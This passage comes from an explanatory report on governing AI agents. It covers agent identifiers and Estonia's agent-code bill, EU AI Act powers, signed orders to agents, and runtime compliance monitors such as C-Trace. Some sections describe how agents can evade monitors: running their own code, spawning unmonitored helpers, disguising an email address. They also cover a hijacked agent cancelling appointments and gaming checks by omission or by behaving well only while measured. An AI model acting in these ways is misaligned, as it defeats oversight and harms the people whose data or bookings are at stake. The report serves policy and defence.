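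Better data might have helped Waymo's cars with the construction zones. Road crews usually plan closures in advance, so the emergency law doesn't fit, but a highway agency could publish each closure as a machine-readable rule. The cars could then have avoided the closed lanes without recognising the cones. This would work only if crews updated the record whenever they started early or moved a closure, a weakness England's system shares.

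The traffic break on Interstate 280 would have been much harder to encode as data. Highway patrol cars slow traffic by driving in front of it, so the restricted area moves with them. Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. An officer would not enter coordinates while driving this way, so the car has to recognize the maneuver.

The November order and a geofencing message could both reach a Waymo car as a change to the map of where it may drive. They differ mainly in the authority behind them. The California DMV's rules require an approved permit to deploy a driverless car on a public road, so the department can keep a company's cars off the road by withholding one. Its new rules also let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending the whole permit.

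A similar order would be easier for AI agents to obey in one respect, because they can't get stuck in traffic as cars can. If a hospital's booking system were overloaded, an official could tell operators to keep their agents away from it for an hour, and the hospital could check its own server to see whether they had gone. But operators of AI agents usually have no permit that the official could restrict if they ignored the order.

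## Identifying AI agents and the legal power to command them

When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the crew can use the car's licence plate to find out which company runs it. But when AI agents slow down a hospital's booking system with thousands of requests, the hospital may see only internet addresses and patients' logins. Someone has to work out who runs the agents before an official can order them away. The official also needs the legal power to give that order, and few laws grant that power over AI agents.

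### What an identifier has to establish

The hospital has four questions, which are much easier to answer for a scooter.

| Question | Shared scooter in Los Angeles | AI agent booking an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is acting? | The scooter's registered identifier shows this | One model may be running in thousands of copies |
| For whom? | A company with a permit | A patient, whose login the agent may be borrowing |
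| With what authority? | The permit sets the limits | The patient's instructions, which the hospital can't see |
| Who can stop it? | The company | The agent's operator, or only the patient if the agent runs on a home computer |

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy, or "instance", of an AI system its own identifier. Suppose a patient has the same assistant open in two conversations, one booking a scan and the other sorting email. A malicious email hijacks the second conversation, and the agent starts cancelling appointments. A user account identifies only the patient, so the hospital would have to block both conversations. With an identifier for each instance, it could block the hijacked one and let the scan booking continue. The identifier would also help a court decide who is liable for the cancellations, since the patient didn't ask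 for them.

In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues compare these identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let a user close one frozen program without shutting down the computer. They note that websites already have partial substitutes, such as OAuth tokens, which give software limited permission to act on someone's account. A token can help the service that issued it trace an incident, but others can learn little from it.

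An identifier also needs proof of ownership, because anyone can copy a number. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, illustrates this with Estonia's personal codes. Every resident has an eleven-digit code that state registries, banks and pharmacies use to find the right record. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but knowing someone else's is useless without that person's ID card or phone and the PIN. Ilves calls the code an address and not a lock. An AI agent would likewise need a public identifier that others could look up and a secret key to prove that the identifier was its own.

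### Registration as an off-switch

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) starts with the problem of whom to sue over an AI agent's actions. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online might sign contracts with suppliers, rent warehouse space and hire people. If it fails to pay a supplier, the supplier has to find the person behind it. Hadfield points out that the law solved this long ago for companies, which register a name and an address for receiving legal papers. She proposes a similar public record for agents, tied to an accountable person or business.

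Legislatures would still have to decide who pays for harm an agent causes. They could make either the user or the developer of the underlying model strictly liable, which means liable without any proof of fault. Hadfield thinks legislatures may eventually let agents own property and be sued themselves, in which case the register would also have to record each agent's assets.

An agent's trading partners would enforce registration. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may legally work in the country, and anyone doing business with an agent would have a similar duty to check its registration. If the government revoked the registration, suppliers and banks would stop dealing with the agent. Officials could therefore shut down its business without connecting to its software, even if the software ran abroad.

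Revocation is a drastic remedy when agents only need to stay away from an overloaded booking system for an hour. A register could offer a milder remedy, such as a temporary suspension at one hospital, but the hospital's software would have to check the register before every booking. Hadfield suggests that buyers of AI models might similarly check a model's registration each time they call it through an API.

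Such checks work only if the hospital can recognise an agent. Chan and colleagues expect that services used only by agents could require an identifier, but that services also used by other systems would find this harder. They doubt that identifiers could cover all software. An agent that uses the hospital's ordinary website with a patient's password looks much like the patient.

### Estonia's agent code

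Estonia is trying to spare people from sharing their passwords with AI agents. People now often have to give an assistant access to everything they can do online. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give agents official digital identities. A user could then limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a set amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* quotes Michal as saying that it must be clear who acts for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

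Estonians already delegate tasks online. An accountant files a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with rights the company has granted, and the tax and customs portal alone offers at least 191 separate permissions. In the design Ilves described in August, each person could get a second code, probably starting with 9, for use by their software. A mandate attached to it might allow the software, until 31 March, to prepare a tax return but not submit it. This design, which Ilves presented as a personal view of the public discussion, is more modest than the legal rights for bots that newspapers reported Estonia was about to grant.

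*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости, reported that the draft law went out in October with 12 days for comment and that practitioners, public agencies and lawyers criticised it. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent the most detailed objections, 11 pages of comments that called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

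Cybernetica's Arne Ansper argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. To prove its identity and sign documents, the agent would also need something about as secure as an Estonian ID card. Giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection would make the whole system less secure. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the fear of robot citizens better than it addresses Ansper's objection, because a bank that receives an agent's code still has to know whether the sender is entitled to use it.

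The government had already narrowed the plan from an earlier version that let companies register agents and let one person have several. At first, only individuals will be able to register agents, one each. The cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Supporters called it bold and critics called it a publicity stunt (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Parliament does not appear to have passed it by early December.

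An Estonian code would show the overloaded hospital whom an agent was booking for. It would be less useful for finding the faulty program, because in Ilves's design the code belongs to the person and stays the same when the person changes software. In a separate project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the state's Information System Authority (RIA) is preparing ways for public services to verify what an agent is authorized to do and trace what it did.

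### Agents that escape the register

Someone who copies an agent can copy its key too, unless the key is stored in hardware it can't be extracted from. Services can limit the damage by accepting only keys that expire within minutes, so each running copy has to keep getting new ones from the operator. The operator could then easily spot a thousand copies renewing under one identity.

Registration is voluntary under the Estonian bill, so owners with bad intentions won't register their agents. The bill will be most useful for honest users who want to limit what their software can do. A compulsory register would catch more agents, but only if services refused unregistered ones, which they would still need a way to recognise.

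A domestic order can't reach agents run from abroad, but domestic banks and hospitals can still refuse to deal with them. Agents on private hardware are harder to control. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run, and build an agent at home. The agent doesn't connect to the internet through a company's server, so an official can address only the user or the services the agent visits. If the agent sends abusive messages or probes websites for weaknesses, its targets never agreed to deal with it and can't stop it simply by refusing its business.

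Registration also takes away users' anonymity. If an agent shows the same code to a pharmacy, a union and a newspaper, anyone who obtains the three records can match them as easily as Ana's scooter trips. Estonia's use of one personal code across registries is convenient because it makes records easy to match. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

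A service often doesn't need to know the name of an agent's user. It could accept a signed statement that a registered person is responsible for the agent and has allowed it to spend up to €200. The statement would identify the person by a different code for each service. The register would record whom each code belongs to and reveal this only under a court order. This would hide users' identities from services such as pharmacies and newspapers, but not from whoever controls the register. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers identity schemes for agents too new to judge and lists tampering, circumvention and cost among the unsolved problems.

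### What the EU AI Act lets authorities see and order

The EU's AI Act mentions APIs in two of its enforcement powers but doesn't mention agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the rules for an agent therefore depend largely on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions usually only has to meet transparency rules, unless it becomes part of something like a credit decision. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents.

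| Article | Who can use it | What it covers | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | National market surveillance authorities | High-risk AI systems | Access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, through an API where appropriate |
| 92 | The AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Access to the model through an API or other technical means, in order to evaluate it |
| 79 | National market surveillance authorities | AI systems that present a risk | Orders to correct, withdraw or recall a system |
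| 93 | The European Commission | General-purpose AI models | Requests to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

These articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that took effect in July appears to have left the two API powers unchanged. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those duties apply, a national authority has little to check with Article 74.

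Both API powers are for investigation, and a regulator could use them without observing a live agent at work. Under Article 74, an authority can examine the data a company used to build a recruitment agent, and it can get the source code if other checks prove insufficient. The data would help explain why the agent rejects older applicants, but wouldn't show which applicants it rejected that day. Under Article 92, the AI Office can put test questions to a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Its request has to state a legal basis, a purpose, reasons and a deadline.

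The Act leaves continuous monitoring to companies. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor how their systems perform after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Authorities can ask for logs, but they get no continuous data feed like the one Los Angeles built for scooters.

The powers to instruct are strong but slow. A national authority can order a company to fix or withdraw a dangerous system by a deadline it sets, at most 15 working days away. The AI Office generally has the same powers over agents whose makers also built the underlying model, which would include OpenAI's own agents. In each case the order goes to a company, whose staff then decide how to carry it out. None of the four articles creates a channel for officials to tell running agents to leave a hospital's server alone for an hour, the way California officials can tell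 robotaxi companies to keep their cars away from a fire.

Hadfield notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots, while the United States has no registration system specifically for AI. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and give them technical help. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies block it, which partly deals with agents abroad. But the filing identifies only a company and its service, so the hospital couldn't use it to find out which of a million running copies was cancelling appointments. The filing requirement also gives the state considerable control over what chatbots may say.

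### An order that software can check

Suppose a legislature did give health authorities a power to direct agents away from an overloaded service. An order might look like this:

```
from:       Northern Health Authority
order no.:  1187
to:         operators of registered agents
action:     make no new requests
service:    St Anne's Hospital appointments
from/until: 14:00 to 15:00, 7 December 2026
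reason:     system overload
appeal:     duty judge, reference 1187
signature:  [made with the authority's secret key]
```

The operator's software would check the signature with the authority's public key and reject the order if the signature was invalid. It would also check whether this authority has the power to close this service, and whether order 1187 is new or a replay of an old one.

These checks belong in ordinary software outside the language model. Otherwise, an official-looking notice on a web page might lead an agent to abandon its task. For security in general, Nannini and colleagues similarly recommend enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the model. Where an agent has created others to help it, the order should go to the software that coordinates them, or the helpers may carry on. Hacker and Holweg want oversight to focus on this "orchestration layer".

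A more basic legal question is whether the authority's software may issue orders without an official. If the software detected the overload and sent order 1187 by itself, the order would be an automated administrative decision. Estonia's justice ministry drafted rules for such decisions in a separate bill, and the University of Tartu's law faculty responded in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026) that the ministry had paid too little attention to their effects on fundamental rights.

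### When the command channel goes wrong

Criminals will want to steal the key the authority uses to sign its orders. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police officers had sent Apple and Meta forged emergency requests for customer data the year before, and that both companies had supplied some. Some of the forged requests to technology companies came from hacked police email accounts. A digital signature would expose an ordinary forgery, but not an order signed with a stolen key. Restricting what each key can authorize limits the damage a thief can do. If the Northern Health Authority's key works only for its own hospitals, and no order lasts longer than four hours, a thief can disrupt bookings at those hospitals for an afternoon. Orders that affect more than one hospital could require signatures from two officials, and operators would need a separate way to learn that a key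 had been cancelled.

An honest mistake could do more damage than a thief, because a correctly signed order goes straight to every agent. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of them couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike then began to release such updates in stages. A regulator could likewise send a new rule to 1% of agents and check the results before sending it to the rest.

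In an emergency there is no time to proceed in stages, so the regulator could restrict itself to a few simple orders that it had tested in advance, such as "make no new requests". Even that order would have to let agents finish or undo a step they had begun. An agent that is moving a patient's appointment, for example, may already have cancelled the old slot when the order arrives, and if it stops there, the patient has no appointment.

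Two authorities can also issue lawful orders that conflict, so that an operator cannot obey both. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order applied even where privacy laws might require deletion. Software could handle such a conflict by choosing the reversible action, in this case keeping the conversations but blocking staff access to them, and reporting the conflict to both authorities. Both outcomes would stay possible, but a legislature or a court would still have to decide which authority prevails. Authorities with narrow powers over separate subjects and territories will also contradict each other less often.

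Political abuse is the most worrying danger, since the person who sends the order may be authorized to use the key. A government could tell agents not to book trains to the capital on the day of a protest. India's experience with internet shutdowns suggests some safeguards. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), a case about Kashmir, the Indian Supreme Court held that the government must publish shutdown orders so that people can challenge them, and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Digital-rights groups have complained that many Indian authorities still don't publish their orders. With a compliance interface, operators' software could enforce publication by rejecting any order that wasn't in a public log.

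Users would also need to know when an order had affected them. If an agent only reports that no trains are available, nobody will appeal. The agent should tell the user which authority blocked the booking, under which order, and where to object. Expiry also shifts some of the burden from users to officials, who have to renew a ban and give their reasons again if they want it to continue.

Estonia already has a data tracker that lets people see which state bodies have looked at their data. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases and has helped expose several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. A bill that the government approved in November would extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the security service. People under surveillance would learn of the surveillance only after the proceedings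 ended. A log of orders to agents might need a similar delay for criminal investigations, but an order to stay away from a hospital or a protest doesn't need to be secret.

### Who pays when the official code is wrong

Suppose a law requires agents to get approval before spending more than $200, including delivery charges, but the government's official code leaves delivery charges out. An agent checks a $190 order with a $15 delivery charge against the code, gets the answer "no approval needed" and pays. The agent has broken the law by spending $205 without approval, even though it followed the official code.

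In a workshop presentation for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a speaker compared responsibility for AI agents to a game of hot potato. The company that trained the model blames the one that built the tool, which blames the one that bought it, and so on. With official code, the government can be blamed too. The speaker thought it premature to give agents legal capacity and preferred to assign responsibility firmly to existing people and organisations. Under that approach, someone must still decide whether the operator, the user or the state is responsible for the $205 purchase.

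Whether the regulator could fine the operator depends on the country. American courts sometimes refuse to let the state punish someone for relying on what an official told them. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they had that right. Courts are less willing to compensate people who lose money through official mistakes. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a personnel office had given a retired Navy welder an outdated rule on how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and he lost six months of payments. The Court refused to restore them because Congress had not authorised the money. An operator that lost sales because official code was too strict would probably get no compensation either.

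The user can still complain about the unapproved purchase. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products put on the market after 9 December 2026, excuses a manufacturer if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. That defence may fail if the manufacturer relied on official code. If only the statute's text is binding, as the OECD proposes, the legal requirement was to count delivery, and the code misstated that requirement. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and property damage, so a user who only wanted $205 back would need another claim.

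A legislature could decide in advance whether an operator is liable for relying on an official machine-readable rule that contains an error. US employers have a complete defence to some wage claims if they relied in good faith on a written ruling from the Labor Department's wage-and-hour administrator, even if a court later finds the ruling wrong. A similar defence for agents could protect an operator that ran the current official version of the rule on accurate facts, until the government announced the error. The operator would need to keep a record of the version it used and the answer it received. Operators deserve at least as much protection when they follow a binding order, because they can't decline to follow it.

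Protecting the operator leaves the loss with the user unless the state pays. If the state had to compensate users, it would have a good reason to test its code before publishing it. But it might also publish less code or warn operators not to rely on it, and operators would then have to go back to interpreting the statute themselves.

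## Checking an AI agent's actions against rules as it runs

Even if the government corrects its code so that delivery charges count towards the $200 limit, something still has to check each purchase against the rule before the agent pays. A runtime monitor can do this automatically. An operator can also instruct the model to check, or rely on a check in the service that the agent calls.

| Where the check sits | What information it has | What it can stop | Main weakness |
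|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The conversation and the agent's plan | Nothing by force, because the model has to comply | The model may misread or ignore the rule |
| A separate monitor | The messages and requests that pass through it, and a record of earlier ones | Any of those requests, before they take effect | Actions can bypass it |
| The tool or service | The request it receives and its own records | That request, whoever sent it | It has no record of what the agent did elsewhere |

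When the card company refused to pay for Marla's rare book, it used a check built into the service. That check could compare the price with a credit limit, but it couldn't detect whether Marla had approved a $205 purchase. A monitor could have detected her approval if it had passed through the monitor.

### One email address

An online shoe shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. When a customer named Tom asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order and then prepares to send his email address to Stride, a company that runs marketing surveys.

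To do this, the agent has to make a tool call, a structured request such as `share_contact(email, Stride)`. The monitor intercepts the call before the tool receives it and records the time and contents. Software that recognises personal data finds an email address in the call, and a table written by the shop lists `share_contact` as a marketing tool. The monitor uses this information to label the event as a disclosure of Tom's email address to Stride for marketing.

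The monitor uses these labels to find the rules that apply, in this case one that requires consent. If the shop's records show that Tom agreed to share his address with Stride, the monitor passes the call on. Otherwise, it blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent can carry on with the refund.

Sometimes the records aren't enough to decide whether a call is allowed. Tom may have agreed to let the shop share his address with "selected partners", and nobody has said whether Stride is one. The monitor can then hold the call and send it to an employee, along with the wording Tom agreed to. The monitor adds an entry to a log whatever the result.

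### The consent rule in symbols

The rule is that whenever data is disclosed, consent was given earlier and has not been withdrawn since. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses it like this:

*□ ( disclose(c, f) → ( ¬withdraw(c, f) S consent(c, f) ) )*

Here *c* is a customer and *f* is a firm. The box □ means "at every point in the record", the arrow → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too", and ¬ means "not". The letter S stands for "since", so *A* S *B* is true if *B* happened at some point and *A* has been true ever since.

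| Step | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | consent(Tom, Stride) | consent(Tom, Stride) |
| 2 | order(Tom) | withdraw(Tom, Stride) |
| 3 | disclose(Tom, Stride) | disclose(Tom, Stride) |

The monitor allows the disclosure in the permitted sequence because Tom consented at step 1 and did not withdraw before step 3. It blocks the disclosure in the forbidden sequence because Tom withdrew at step 2, which cancelled his consent. If he had consented again after step 2, the monitor would have allowed the disclosure.

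The monitor can keep one yes-or-no value for each customer-firm pair instead of searching the whole history each time. A consent event sets the value to yes, a withdrawal sets it to no, and the monitor reads it whenever the agent tries to disclose something.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows six lawful reasons for sharing data, but the formula includes only consent. For example, the shop can give a courier Tom's address without his consent because the sale requires it to deliver his shoes. Whoever codes the rule has to list such purposes as exceptions.

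### A monitor tested on four agents

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* presents C-Trace, a working monitor for four GDPR duties. An agent must have consent before it processes data for purposes that need it, use data only for declared purposes, collect no more than a purpose requires, and disclose nothing about a person after that person has asked for erasure. Only the business's own consent form or register can create a consent event, so the monitor ignores a customer's claim in the chat to have already agreed. Unlike the formula above, C-Trace's consent rule only looks for an earlier consent and has no clause for withdrawal, so as published it would allow the forbidden sequence.

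The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, one each for a shop, an airline, a medical service and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. The researchers set the agents up not to refuse requests, so that the results would measure the monitor rather than the model's own refusals. They tested each agent in 400 conversations in which a user tried to make it break one of the duties, and in 100 harmless ones.

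For comparison, the researchers ran the same conversations with no monitor, with a keyword filter that blocked sensitive kinds of data, and with Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal information. These are the results for the shop:

| Check | Attempts that led to marketing without consent | Attempts that led to collecting unneeded data | Harmless conversations with something blocked |
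|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Presidio | 98% | 15% | 2% |
| C-Trace, with correct labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The keyword filter and Presidio examine each message separately. They can spot a passport number, but they can't distinguish a marketing email sent with consent from one sent without it, because that depends on earlier messages. The keyword filter also interfered with 98–100% of harmless conversations at the bank, because the bank had to check new customers' identities, which requires the kinds of data that the filter blocked.

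C-Trace's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program that judged whether an attempt had succeeded used the same event labels as the monitor and checked nearly the same conditions. With correct labels, C-Trace could hardly fail, and the researchers say the result doesn't guarantee similar performance in real use.

The tests with deliberately introduced errors are a better guide. When the researchers removed 10% of the data labels at random, C-Trace missed up to 12% of the violations that an unmonitored agent would have committed. With half the labels missing, it missed up to 60%. Adding false labels at a rate of 10% made it block something in up to 16% of harmless conversations. Missing labels did not weaken enforcement of the rule against undeclared purposes, but only because the researchers left the purpose labels intact.

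They also asked a language model to judge 251 of the violations using the text of the GDPR. Its verdicts matched the test's in 88% of all cases but only 71% of those about consent, partly because it is unclear when consent is needed to use a support channel for another purpose. In some of these cases, a monitor can apply its rule perfectly and still be wrong about the law.

### Using a language model as the judge

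With C-Trace, someone has to write each rule in code. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried to automate that step. A language model read a company's documents, picked out the rules and sorted them by whether they allowed or prohibited an input or output. The system turned the rules and some examples into instructions for a second model, which judged each message to and from an agent. In a human resources application, for example, this model should allow a request to update an address but block a message that contains the address itself.

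The documents were product designs, technical designs and instructions taken from code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on legislation. The experiment covered two internal applications, one for human resources and one for computer security. Engineers reviewed the instructions and asked for minor changes before deployment.

The first step worked poorly. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that engineers had written themselves for human resources and 19% of those for security. For the second step, Kholkar and Ahuja tested the models on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. GPT-4o judged 68–73% of them correctly, and the smallest model 32–42%.

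Newer models would probably do better, but a judge that gets more than a quarter of messages wrong shouldn't make the final decision on whether Tom's email address leaves the shop. Kholkar and Ahuja recommend it as a first line of defence, with people reviewing unclear cases. That is reasonable if the judge's mistakes are mostly blocking harmless messages, but an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish those mistakes from letting harmful messages through.

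Fixed software around a model can make its behaviour more consistent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an Australian experiment in which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put ten models inside a layer of rules that controlled their sources and told them when to refuse. The layer cut the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 96 percentage points to 22, and every model refused more accurately. But the experiment tested models answering questions, not agents taking actions, and language models had drafted the questions.

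### Policy Cards

A monitor also needs its rules in a format that software can load. *Policy Cards* specifies a file with ten sections that cover where the rules apply, what the agent may do, what evidence it must keep and who reviews it. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on and a condition. Its effect is to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. The agent can read the card itself, or a separate gateway can enforce it.

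The main example is a bank's payments agent. In simplified form, three of its rules are:

```
ALLOW      if identity confirmed, risk score < 0.70,
           amount <= £2,000 and payee is not new
ESCALATE   if risk score >= 0.70,
           or payee is new and amount >= £1,000
DENY       if identity not confirmed,
           or payee is on a sanctions list
```

A £5,000 payment to a familiar payee with a low risk score is too large for the first rule and does not trigger any of the others. Unless another rule on the card covers it, the result depends on what the bank's software does by default. A risky payment to someone on a sanctions list matches two rules, so the software also needs an order of priority for the rules.

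The *Policy Cards* format comes with a validator, which rejects a card that lacks a section or has an expiry date before its start date. *Policy Cards* does not list a search for gaps between rules among its validation checks. The worked examples, for a bank, a medical service and a military planner, pass validation, which shows that the format can express such rules but not how often an agent or gateway would apply them correctly.

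### The legal interlock and the regulation record

Two other proposals try to connect a monitor to the law itself. The November 2026 version of *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a "legal interlock", software that attaches to each registered agent and checks its actions against contracts and other legal documents. These documents can incorporate legislation and court decisions by reference.

The interlock can allow an action, deny it, escalate it to a person or forward it to a central system that has more information. For example, when a bank's agent prepares a payment, the interlock compares it with the client's instruction and the agent's spending limit, and can forward a larger payment to the central system. A machine-learning component can make a decision stricter, but it can't turn a refusal into permission. If a person approves an escalated action, the interlock carries out exactly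 what they approved.

A version of this system is running in simulations on a supercomputer, but the results have not yet been published, and neither have measurements of how much the interlock slows an agent down. Its designers have not yet written the detailed specification for how agents from different organisations would prove their authority to each other.

*Constitutional AI Protocol* (Sato, 2026) proposes a "regulation record", a structured file that sits between a legal text and the code that enforces it. A lawyer would fill in the record, a regulator or a licensed company would sign it, and software would convert it into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A developer could then import the GDPR like a software library. The operator would have to review an update before installing it if it might prohibit something that used to be allowed.

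The sample record for the GDPR denies an action if nobody has supplied a lawful basis, or if the basis is consent and a field called `data_subject_consent` isn't true. Other software has to find out whether the person consented and fill in the field. Another sample prohibits genocide by checking a field that contains an assessment of genocide risk. That assessment, which is harder than enforcing the rule, also has to be made outside the record.

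Sato's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. The June version, which expires on 10 December 2026, reports no implementation or test. The samples name the European Data Protection Board and the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network as certifiers but have placeholders where the signatures should be, so they are not evidence that either body has approved anything.

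### Is a regulator connected to any of this?

No regulator appears to be connected to a runtime monitor for AI agents as of early December 2026. Researchers have built such monitors, but in these the operator chooses the rules and keeps the log.

C-Trace comes closest to letting an outsider check an agent's compliance. It also includes a version of its rules that an auditor can run on a stored log, and this version's results matched the live monitor's on all 720 sequences compared. A regulator could use it to look for violations after the fact without a permanent connection to the shop. The results would still depend on the shop's event labels and on the shop having kept a complete log.

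Even the work inside companies is at an early stage. *Machine-readable governance*, published by the non-profit Open Data Institute in September 2026, announces a project to find out whether businesses can enforce rules such as purpose limits when an agent uses their data.

### What a monitor can miss

The agent can write to Stride that Tom's email address is his first and last name at a well-known email provider. The message has no @ sign, so software that searches for the usual pattern would miss the address. A language model would probably recognize it, but is slower and makes its own mistakes. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* recommends that a monitor block an action when it can't classify the data involved. This protects Tom but also blocks more messages that are harmless.

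C-Trace's rule checks took a median of 1.8 millionths of a second per event, which is negligible compared with the tens or hundreds of milliseconds a typical model or tool call takes. But those checks used simple pattern-matching for data labels. A monitor that asks another model to judge every message could add a noticeable delay, and one that asks an employee could add hours.

Records can also go out of date. If Tom withdraws consent on the shop's website and the monitor updates its copy every ten minutes, the agent may disclose his address in the meantime. The legal interlock has this problem when it loses its connection, because it keeps using the last rules and permissions it received until they expire. Marino and Lane (2026) write in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that an automated compliance check would need complete, current and verifiable information. They note that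 verifying this information without direct access to it is still an open problem.

A monitor also has no control over actions that don't pass through it. An agent that can write and run its own programs might contact Stride from inside one of them. The monitor would record only that the agent had run some code, unless the operator had also restricted the program's network access. An agent might also create a helper outside the system that assigns monitors, so the helper would have none. Under the legal interlock proposal, other organisations would refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid credential, but this works only with organisations that have joined the scheme.

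Several agents can also cause harm together even when each acts lawfully. One of the shop's agents gives Stride a list of order numbers and shoe sizes for market research, with no names or addresses. Another gives Stride order numbers and email addresses so that it can contact customers who agreed to be asked about their delivery. Stride can match the two lists and learn what each person bought. Neither monitor can detect this because each has checked only one list.

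The shop could solve this by giving both monitors a shared record, but that record would hold a lot of personal data. If the two agents belonged to different companies, the companies would have to share customer data with each other to prevent a privacy violation.

### Will cheap compliance change when regulation is worthwhile?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that progress in AI would reduce the cost of regulating AI, which could justify rules that are now too expensive. As AI improves, the paper argues, it will be able to test other AI systems, write safety reports, watch for incidents and keep up with changes in the law. For example, suppose a consent rule for agents would prevent $5 million of harm a year but cost businesses $8 million in staff time. The rule wouldn't be worth having at that cost, but it would be if software cut the cost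 to $2 million.

O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Marino and Lane cite another that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. They also go further than O'Keefe and Frazier, arguing that automation is inevitable because AI systems change too quickly for people to inspect them.

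O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws include an "automatability trigger" and take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law restricting the export of AI models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found a tool that could identify those models. The tool could wrongly flag at most 1% of other models, miss at most 1% of the covered ones, and cost at most $10,000 per check. These figures are only illustrations.

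Timing is the most serious difficulty, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Dangerous abilities may arrive before the tool that makes compliance affordable, and the law would then not be in force when the public most needed it. They expect the trigger to encourage developers to build the tool, because it would create a market for it. But the companies the law would regulate have the opposite incentive, because they stay unregulated as long as no tool qualifies. A legislature could address both problems by setting a date on which the law takes effect even if no tool qualifies.

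Measuring a 1% error rate is also hard when people disagree about the right answer, because it requires a large set of cases with agreed answers. The C-Trace study lacked such a set for consent. A trigger would therefore suit a rule about a recorded yes or no better than a rule about whether a message is misleading.

A monitor with low error rates can still give employees many false alarms to review. If the shop's agents make 10,000 disclosures a day and ten are unlawful, a monitor with 1% error rates would catch nearly all ten but would also stop about 100 lawful ones. About nine in ten of the cases employees reviewed would be false alarms. The legal interlock records who approved each action, which makes careless approvals easier to trace but doesn't prevent them.

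Some costs of following a rule don't come from checking, so cheaper monitoring can't reduce them. If customers refuse consent, the shop loses whatever Stride would have paid for their addresses. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that makes developers wait six months before releasing a model, a wait that software can't shorten. They also accept that some tests need people, and that it would be difficult to predict how much a tool would save each company.

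Under one proposal, proper use of an approved tool could count as evidence of compliance or earn a company fewer inspections. A company that gave the tool false or incomplete information would lose those benefits. To enforce this, the regulator would still need its own way to find out what the agents had done.

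## How regulated parties and agents game the interface

Gaming means satisfying or deceiving a compliance check while defeating the purpose of the rule. For example, an operator can pass every automatic check by leaving awkward facts out of its reports. Companies gamed regulators long before AI agents existed. Some sent false or selective information, some behaved well only while someone was measuring, and some followed the exact words of a rule in a way that defeated its purpose.

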